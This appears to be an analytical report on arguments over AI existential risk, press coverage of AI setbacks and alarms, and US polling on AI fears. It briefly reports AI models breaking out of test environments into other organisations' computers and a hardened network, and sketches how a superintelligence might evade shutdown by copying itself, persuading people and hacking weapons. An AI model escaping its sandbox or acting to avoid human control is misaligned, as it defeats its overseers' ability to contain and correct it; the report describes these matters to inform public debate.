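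Torben Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints, which include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to terrible weapons, and failing to switch it off. People can intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the disaster.

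Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence are worth little. A superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons instead of waiting for permission, and keep copies of itself in many places. This reply is convincing if the system is vastly more able than people from the start. It is weaker if the system is only slightly more able, because depending on human technicians could then be a real handicap.

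They consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. Developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do, and competition gives them a reason to play down the risk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in March 2023. OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. This was a short pause by one company, far less than all the leading companies stopping together before an incident.

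The checkpoints are also mostly about extinction. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen doesn't need an automated economy. More importantly, a chance to intervene is useful only to people with a response ready. If everyone recognised a checkpoint but safeguards were still years away, the only options would be to carry on without them or to stop for years, which no company has come close to doing. So the checkpoint argument is a better reason to prepare early than to wait.

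### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen is not very worried for a different reason. He thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) notes that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to imagine things falling apart than holding together.

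Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Being unable to predict what it would do would not lead anyone to conclude that it was harmless. Listing 99 things the aliens might want besides harming us, and giving each of the 100 possibilities a 1% chance, would not make the starship any safer.

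Past cases do not settle the matter either. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture, and none killed everyone. Alexander counters that on about a dozen occasions one of our ancestral species gave rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped it out. The chance of disaster is near 0% by the first comparison and near 100% by the second, so the estimate depends on which one fits AI better.

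The fallacy is real, and Cowen seems to commit it when he says that "all the possibilities are distant." But Alexander's own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% chance, has a similar flaw. Applied separately to extinction, a golden age and something in between, it gives chances that add up to 150%. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* offers a better lesson, that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

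Cowen also has a better argument, which Alexander leaves out of his three attempts to reconstruct the case. He thinks the unusually stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so the choice is between upheaval with AI's benefits and upheaval without them. He adds that AI might help with other threats to humanity, and that China might take the lead if America waited. Whether or not these claims are right, they concern the downsides of holding AI back and don't depend on uncertainty being reassuring. Cowen also rejects premise 4, since he supports research on making AI do what people intend and has funded some of it.

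### What early action costs

Richards and colleagues give the fullest account of these drawbacks. Governments and researchers can address only so many problems, so a focus on extinction could draw effort away from dealing with surveillance, biased systems and job losses. Rules for imagined future systems may also suit present ones badly. For example, a ban on publishing models openly might help contain a dangerous AI, but it could also protect the largest companies from competition and make models harder to inspect. Cowen also worries about political freedom. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to give the state more power in response to a danger that is far from certain.

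Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that attention to extinction has distracted from other problems so far. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is some evidence against the complaint about distraction, but it is barely relevant to the worries about competition and freedom, which depend on which laws pass.

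The drawbacks of acting early come mainly from rules. Research has much smaller drawbacks, and people can abandon it if it leads nowhere. Some preparation falls between the two. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, recommends building the capacity to make better decisions about AI without trying to predict exactly what will come.

### A worked example

Suppose safeguards take eight years to prepare, and the chance that dangerous AI arrives is 10% within five years, 30% within ten and 60% within twenty. These figures are illustrative, but they imply a 50% chance by about 2043, a few years before the expert panel's median date for its own milestone. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, it grows by 4 percentage points a year from year 5 to year 10, and by 3 points a year from then to year 20.

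If work starts today, the safeguards are ready in year 8. The chance that the danger arrives first is

10% + 3 × 4% = 22%.

If work starts in five years, they are ready in year 13, and the chance is

30% + 3 × 3% = 39%.

It might seem that five quiet years would be reassuring. But if the forecast was right and nothing had happened by year 5, the chance of trouble during the next eight years would be

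(39% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 32%.

Someone who started then would have a higher chance of being too late than someone who starts today.

The argument from present-day limitations implies waiting until today's failures disappear. If safeguards take eight years to prepare and the failures disappear two years before dangerous AI arrives, the safeguards will be six years late, whatever the date. Over twenty years, the chance of facing the danger unprepared is then the full 60%, compared with 22% if work starts now. Waiting for this signal works only if it comes at least eight years ahead, and even the news of fission came only six and a half years before Hiroshima. Letter counting could be an even worse signal, since OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network within months of its voice mode miscounting the e's in "seventeen".

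Ng's claim that early work is useless can change the answer. Suppose each of the next five years of work achieves only a fifth of what a year would achieve later. Five years of early work then save just one year, and the safeguards are ready in year 12. Or suppose early rules commit everyone to a poor approach, which adds two years to the job. The table gives the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the safeguards.

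| Assumption | Start now | Start in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards take eight years | 22% | 39% |
| Early work is 80% wasted | 36% | 39% |
| Early rules add two years | 30% | 39% |
| Safeguards take only two years | 4% | 18% |

If early rules added more than five years, starting now would be worse than waiting. Otherwise the choice depends on what early action costs. It is worthwhile if

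d × q × L > C,

where d is the reduction in the chance of being unprepared, q is the chance that being unprepared leads to a catastrophe, L is how bad the catastrophe would be, and C is the cost of acting early, including any harm it does.

Suppose q is 10%. If early work is fully effective, d is 17 percentage points, and it is worth sacrificing up to 1.7% of L to do the work. If the work is mostly wasted, d is 3 points and the limit falls to 0.3%. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, this lower limit is equivalent to 300,000 lives. A research programme would sacrifice far less than that, but a long ban on advanced AI that also delayed new medicines might sacrifice more. On these figures, even mostly wasted research is worth doing, but a sceptic could reasonably oppose some early rules.

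A sceptic could also argue that safeguards will be quick to build. If they took only two years, a warning two years ahead would be enough, and waiting for one would be much more sensible. But nobody knows how long they will take, and people are unlikely to find out without trying to build some.

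## How news coverage treats failures and warnings

People can only prepare for a danger they have heard about, and most people hear about AI from the news. News outlets report a launch or a resignation on the day it happens but seldom report a measurement that doubles every few months, so coverage often treats one event as representative of AI as a whole. In August 2025, many outlets asked whether progress had stopped after a disappointing product came out, and thirteen months later they asked whether humanity would survive the decade after someone resigned. Neither story was mainly about how much AI had improved in between, which was a great deal.

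### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the launch went badly. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the company presented the model as a significant step towards AGI and removed the older models the same day. Some users had built their work around those models, and others had grown attached to them. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring back GPT-4o and admitted that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

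It was also hard to tell which model "GPT-5" referred to, because a router (software that picks a model for each request) might send a question to the strongest version or to a weak one. Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, a well-known writer on AI, who pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first in one comparison of models on its highest setting but below the older GPT-4.1 on its lowest. Calcalist reports that the router also malfunctioned on launch day. Many people who tried GPT-5 that week and found it dull were probably using one of its weaker versions.

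Headlines after GPT-5's launch were gloomy. New Scientist announced that "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", the New Yorker asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a launch-day article, the computer scientist David Bader had already said that improvements were slowing down. Wilkins wrote in Futurism, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, that the research community was unconvinced by the industry's hopes. Although the headline referred to "scientists", the article relied largely on what one man, Gary Marcus, had told the New Yorker, and he had been saying this for years.

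The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that these articles made inconsistent comparisons. They compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but described GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. When Lovely asked New Scientist's reporter which tests showed the smaller improvement, the reporter named MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table adds two measures that Lovely preferred.

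| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | No figure | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| METR's time horizon, as estimated in 2025 | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gains on the first two tests. GPT-4 gained 67 points on HumanEval, which left only 33 to gain, and GPT-5 gained 26 of them. But GPT-5 made the larger improvement when measured by the share of problems left unsolved. GPT-4 cut that share to a third of what it had been, and GPT-5 cut it to a fifth of what GPT-4 had left.

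The time horizon has no maximum, so it suits the comparison better. It grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI made the same comparison and got 36-fold and 25-fold. Lovely conceded that this looks like a relative slowdown, but the second interval was shorter, at 29 months against 34. On Lovely's figures, the horizon doubled every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months after it, so growth did not slow. METR later revised its estimates to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, which makes the second increase about 62-fold.

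Lovely's most striking numbers, the 2.8% and 65% on SWE-bench Verified, are also the weakest. The 2.8% comes from a simple set-up in which software fetched some files and GPT-4 Turbo wrote an answer. When researchers let the same model work as an agent, it scored about 22% on the benchmark's leaderboard. Going from 22% to 65% in under two years is still fast, but Lovely's comparison partly shares the fault that Lovely found in the headlines.

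GPT-5 felt like a small step partly because OpenAI had released so many models between it and GPT-4. Its reasoning model o3 had come out in April, with a time horizon of about two hours on METR's revised figures. Lovely thinks OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5 and that it would have deserved the name more. Someone who had used o3 for four months had already seen most of the progress since GPT-4.

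### What OpenAI had promised

People who were disappointed by GPT-5 also had a good case, as long as the question was about OpenAI. Altman had said that GPT-5 was like an expert with a PhD in every subject and that it had made him feel "useless relative to the AI". In *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, Karpf compared the launch to that of Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was better than its rivals but disappointing after a year of promises. He argued that critics were only holding the technology to the standard its own promoters had set. GPT-5 failed by that standard because it miscounted the b's in "blueberry" and still made things up. Cal Newport made a similar complaint on NPR, according to Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered*.

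Comparing GPT-5 with Altman's promises is a fair way to judge a company that was raising enormous sums on the strength of its forecasts, but it is a poor way to measure progress, because the result depends on how much he exaggerated. If he had promised less, coverage would have been more favorable even though the model would have been just as capable. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a forum post, argues that even if GPT-5 was a small step, AI progress had not necessarily stalled.

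Newport also made a technical argument, which deserves more attention than the New Yorker headline. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of the article, Newport explains that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved mainly because OpenAI made them bigger and trained them on more text. After GPT-4 this produced smaller gains, so the companies turned to post-training, which Newport compares to tuning a car instead of building a faster one. Newport concluded that post-training would bring useful products but no more large leaps. The description of the change in method was broadly right, but the conclusion held up for only about six months. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, more than three times GPT-5's, and the mathematical proofs followed in the autumn.

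The Financial Times quoted only part of a statement by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The quoted part said that people would naturally focus on AI's uses more than on abstract ideas like AGI. Brundage then published the rest, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly and that today's systems were very limited compared with what was coming. According to Obsolete, the newspaper updated the article without mentioning the change in a correction.

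### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Two days after GPT-5 launched, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the post as a claim that people remain firmly in charge. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the full post with Tyler Cowen's endorsement. Cowen liked GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both good and bad.

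Sacks's reasoning was better than the slogan. He said the warnings had assumed a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves every rival behind. Instead, he said, the leading models scored about the same, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. The models also could not set their own objectives, and people had to prompt them at length and check the results. Sacks allowed that this might change.

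These observations are evidence against the claim that a take-off was already under way. But *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of that kind, put the decisive events in 2027, so the state of the market in August 2025 could not refute it. Similar scores across companies are reassuring only about the risk that one company or one machine seizes all the power. The risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen is more worrying when five companies have such a model than when only one does.

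Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks and said that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Here a policymaker was using the argument from present-day limitations, concluding that a class of forecasts was false because one product had disappointed its users.

It is less clear how much policy changed as a result. Obsolete points out that soon after Sacks's post, Trump allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, which the government had blocked, but the timing doesn't show that the post influenced the decision. Platformer notes that the government was to receive 15% of the revenue, which is reason enough to allow the sales whatever anyone thought about AGI. But a think-tank researcher told the Financial Times that the administration's eagerness to export American AI probably reflected a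 changed belief about a sudden take-off.

Lovely later interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety about the setback, and Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reproduces the opening of the resulting article. Most said they now expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish was relieved to have more time. Stuart Russell said that the case for concern had never been about imminence, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI even 30 years away would justify a large effort now. Daniel Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". That seems unfair to Sacks's post, which was mostly accurate about the market. The competition he described was still strong a year later. Krishnan's use of "proven" has held up much less well, although AGI in the strict sense had still not arrived.

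### The September 2026 alarm

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Five days later the count was 169 million, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), who put this at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Timing probably explains the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Rank does not explain it, since Leike had led safety research at OpenAI and was far more senior than Coxon.

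Coxon's posts were more specific than most of the headlines, and the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* gives a fairly full account of them. Coxon said that many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to race in case someone less careful got there first. He thought this was too large a gamble for a company to take on its own. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories to slow down, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

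Coxon's most widely repeated claim was that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This is a claim about what people believe, and Coxon was in a good position to make it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it the next day when he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's less famous remark that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This remark is arguably more important than his estimate, because it describes something he knows about directly, while the 10% is a guess about the future.

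Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) collected several headlines as signs of a convenient panic, including Wired's "Why So Many AI Researchers Think the Machines Could Kill Everyone". Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News media column, recounts Coxon's appearances on two American news channels and observes that the journalists covering the story had little idea how serious the threat was. On CNN, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but that the chance of things going wrong was "not that high". In the Irish Times, Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) complained that the coverage gave people too few answers.

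Philip Ball complained in *Prospect* that journalists hardly examined where the claims came from because they assumed that the people who make a technology know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented how news outlets were deciding who counted as an expert. In her view, they believed the industry's enthusiasts and doomsayers uncritically, while ignoring critics or labelling them "sceptics".

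Ball and Bender are partly right. An insider knows how a laboratory trains its models, what the unreleased ones can do and how worried the staff are. But whether AI could kill everyone also depends on biology, weapons, power grids and politics. Talking Points Memo agrees with Marcus that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about those fields. An interviewer could have asked Coxon about that without doubting his sincerity.

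But outsiders can be overconfident too. In November the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming", in a post that Common Dreams quotes, though expertise in cosmology doesn't make that easier to know. The press didn't always prefer insiders, either. In August 2025 it favored Marcus, a critic from outside the companies. Journalists seem to have turned to whoever suited the event, an outsider for a disappointing product and an insider for a frightening resignation.

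Sceptics are not the only people who object to the industry's dominance. Common Dreams also quotes Will Fithian, the statistician who examined METR's time horizons, as saying that public debate should stop "taking its cues from the AI industry". He wants the companies to stop training new frontier models immediately.

The harshest critic was the technology writer Karl Bode. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) says that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, offered no evidence, and served the interests of companies that want their software to seem powerful. The point about evidence has some force. Bode also accuses Coxon of claiming that software had become sentient, but the posts that the Associated Press quoted don't make that claim. They say that superhuman systems will come soon. Some of the coverage was more careful than Bode allows. The Associated Press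 reported suspicions of a marketing stunt and noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

The story soon became partisan. Senator Bernie Sanders took up Coxon's warning and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. People on the right accused Coxon of being a plant, "with little evidence", according to a Washington Post report quoted in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026). Coxon went on Fox News and said that Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China.

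Asked whether AI worried him, Trump at first said that it did not, and that his concern was falling behind China. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

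Trump's tone changed in under two months, but the change in policy was limited. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management and also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The coverage may have influenced him, but so may the break-ins, the companies or the midterm elections, and the order of events is not enough to tell which.

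### Do early alarms breed disbelief?

People often worry that alarming coverage will lead the public to stop listening when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Coverage of GPT-2 is an early example in AI. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Journalists wrote headlines calling it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Two months later, Marcus was collecting examples of absurd sentences it had produced.

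OpenAI had described its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a precaution under uncertainty, so calling it a false prediction is a bit harsh. Later models did put a lot of machine-written junk on the internet. But "too dangerous to release" became an easy joke because the warning came several years early, about a model too weak to do much harm.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. People who remembered GPT-2 might have seen this as a repeat. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about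 seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Some claims about Mythos were exaggerated, but the capabilities behind them were real. The announcement sounded like the one for GPT-2, a model that could barely write a coherent page. A reader who dismissed Mythos because of that resemblance would have been badly prepared for December, when OpenAI's models broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run.

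Nobody seems to have measured whether the GPT-2 episode made people doubt later warnings. Research on other hazards is mixed. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. But Dow and Cutter found in 1998 that residents of the Carolinas who had been through unnecessary hurricane evacuations were hardly less willing to leave the next time. People learn within hours or days whether a tornado or hurricane warning was right, but they can't check a warning about the next decade for years, and each uneventful month in the meantime can seem like evidence against it.

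Some false alarms are also unavoidable if people warn about unlikely disasters at the right time. Suppose experts raise an alarm whenever they see a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that they judge the chances perfectly. The probability that five independent alarms in a row all come to nothing is

0.9^5 = 59%.

Five failed alarms would therefore be more likely than not, even if the forecasters were flawless. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%, there would be a 90% chance that the disaster would not happen by 2036, and people would then tell him he had been wrong. Failed alarms should still count against someone who called disaster certain or likely each time. The public needs the probability and the date to tell these two kinds of forecaster apart, and a headline such as "AI could kill us all" gives neither.

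### What content analyses have found

Two dramatic episodes are weak evidence about ordinary coverage, which researchers have studied by classifying large numbers of articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 articles that mentioned harms from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model sorted the harms into seven categories, and its choices agreed well with the researchers' on a sample of 300.

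The American articles mentioned other risks more often than extinction. Of these articles, 37% mentioned social, economic or environmental harms, 31% mentioned deliberate misuse, and 20% fell in a category that covers both failures of AI systems, such as chatbot errors, and dangerous abilities, including those that could lead to human extinction. Within that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about what AI could not do, such as its crude and easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about loss of control and extinction.

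On this evidence, American readers may have learned different things about AI from news under the same general heading. But the finding rests on examples rather than a count, and outlets rated as right-wing supplied only about 6% of the American articles. The researchers could also retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links. By September 2026 the politics looked rather different, as Sanders was spreading the warning and critics on the right were calling it a plot.

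An older Reuters Institute study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of reporting in six British outlets. It found that most articles were prompted by industry concerns and that industry supplied more sources than any other group. In 2024 the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concluded from several studies that coverage still often took claims about AI at face value. This supports Bender, although the claims those studies examined were mostly about products and profits.

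Newer studies find less fault with the coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined how three leading American newspapers presented the costs and benefits of AI and whose views they cited. It found that the coverage was mostly cautious and dealt more with present uses than imagined futures, but was more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools. Business coverage may be more positive overall. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47% of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies in 2025 as positive and 32% as neutral.

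The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes another study, which argues that "hype" is the wrong word for this coverage. The study found that three newspapers presented AI as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. That description fits the coverage in September 2026 quite well, since a young man who quits and warns the world is easier to dramatize than statistical uncertainty.

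### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms was common well before September 2026. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". People who make this complaint assume that worry is limited, so more worry about one danger leaves less for the others.

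*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

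Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but quite large for reading five headlines.

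In the first experiment, the rating of AI's ability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. It should have fallen if extinction stories were a distraction. In the third, the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with more participants, found no such drop, and if anything the rating rose slightly. Across all groups in that experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading extinction headlines.

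The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, because participants answered just after reading. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas editors and legislators have limited space and time and must choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the results weigh against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to public agendas, research money and regulators' attention.

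A rise in talk of extinction alongside neglect of present harms would not prove that one caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that ChatGPT may have produced both the investment boom and the fear of extinction. Researchers could test the complaint about editors by studying September 2026, because that surge in extinction stories had a clear starting date. They could count articles on surveillance, biased systems and lost jobs in the weeks before and after Coxon resigned, and see whether their number fell or AI took up more of the news.

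## What the public believes and why

American polls find that most people are worried about AI, which suggests that its visible failures have not convinced them it is harmless. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

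Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had been in the news for two weeks by then, probably explains little of the 73%, because a similar question got a similar answer three years earlier. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters in which three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI sponsored the survey, so the wording may have favoured that answer.

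The argument from present-day limitations therefore seems to be much more common in newspaper columns than among the public. Some of the 25% may well rely on it. Others may think that machines have no motive to harm anyone, or may never have thought about the matter. Asking people how worried they are does not distinguish between these groups.

### How large people think the danger is

Other polls that autumn covered the size of the danger. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of one that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes another, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post.

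| Poll | Dates and sample (2026) | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk 33% |

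Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be "somewhat concerned" about it but would probably not call the risk high, so the 73% and the 33% can both be accurate. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, which is fair if that includes a small risk.

The 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are harder to interpret. Roser, who compared five surveys for Our World in Data, left out every poll that used an online panel anyone can join, because the results can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Politico's poll was online, and 17% of people on the left and 17% on the right chose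 its most extreme answer. Both careless clicking and genuine agreement would produce that pattern.

### Concern and priority

In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also said it about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. People can express concern about everything at once, so these results don't show what they want the government to do first.

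Extinction ranks lower when people compare it with other dangers from AI. Late in 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov. The Decoder reports that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, while AI going rogue came last, at 27%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. In the Ipsos poll, more people saw a high risk of hacking (73%), job losses (65%) or people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) than of extinction.

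However, the danger people think most likely may not be the one they think most important. A person could think hacking almost certain and extinction unlikely, and still want the government to deal with extinction first because it is so much worse. To measure priority, a pollster has to ask what people would give up. Quinnipiac did a little of this, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. But people who already think AI is moving too fast would give up little by accepting a delay.

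Local politics is a harder test of public concern, because taking part takes time. The dispute that had reached the midterm campaigns by October was about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 65% of Americans opposed one in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Worry about extinction is widespread, but there is much less sign that people vote or organise because of it.

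### How wording moves the numbers

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Pew had asked almost the same question in February, but with a "not sure" option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The two polls are eight months apart, but the comparison suggests that people without an opinion tend to choose "about right" when they can't answer "not sure". The "too fast" figure looks reliable, but it doesn't show what people think AI is moving too fast for, which could be schools, jobs or human control.

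The result is more lopsided when people must choose between two options. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development.

The share of people who want to stop AI depends even more on the question. Three polls asked about this between 13 and 27 September 2026. Politico's respondents could favour a pause, favour continuing or say they didn't know, and 48% favoured a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that very few of 2,051 adults wanted to stop AI completely. A campaigner could therefore cite a real poll to claim either that about half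 the country wants a halt or that hardly anyone does. Most people probably want AI to slow down and choose "pause" when a poll offers nothing closer.

Roser compared five surveys of more general attitudes and found the same sensitivity. In a Pew survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer, that they felt both equally. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and 42% said AI was good for society. The 9% therefore doesn't show that hardly anyone likes AI. Still, all five surveys found more negative than positive views.

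### Changes over time and between countries

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans about their concern and excitement over AI, and *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the full series of results.

| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
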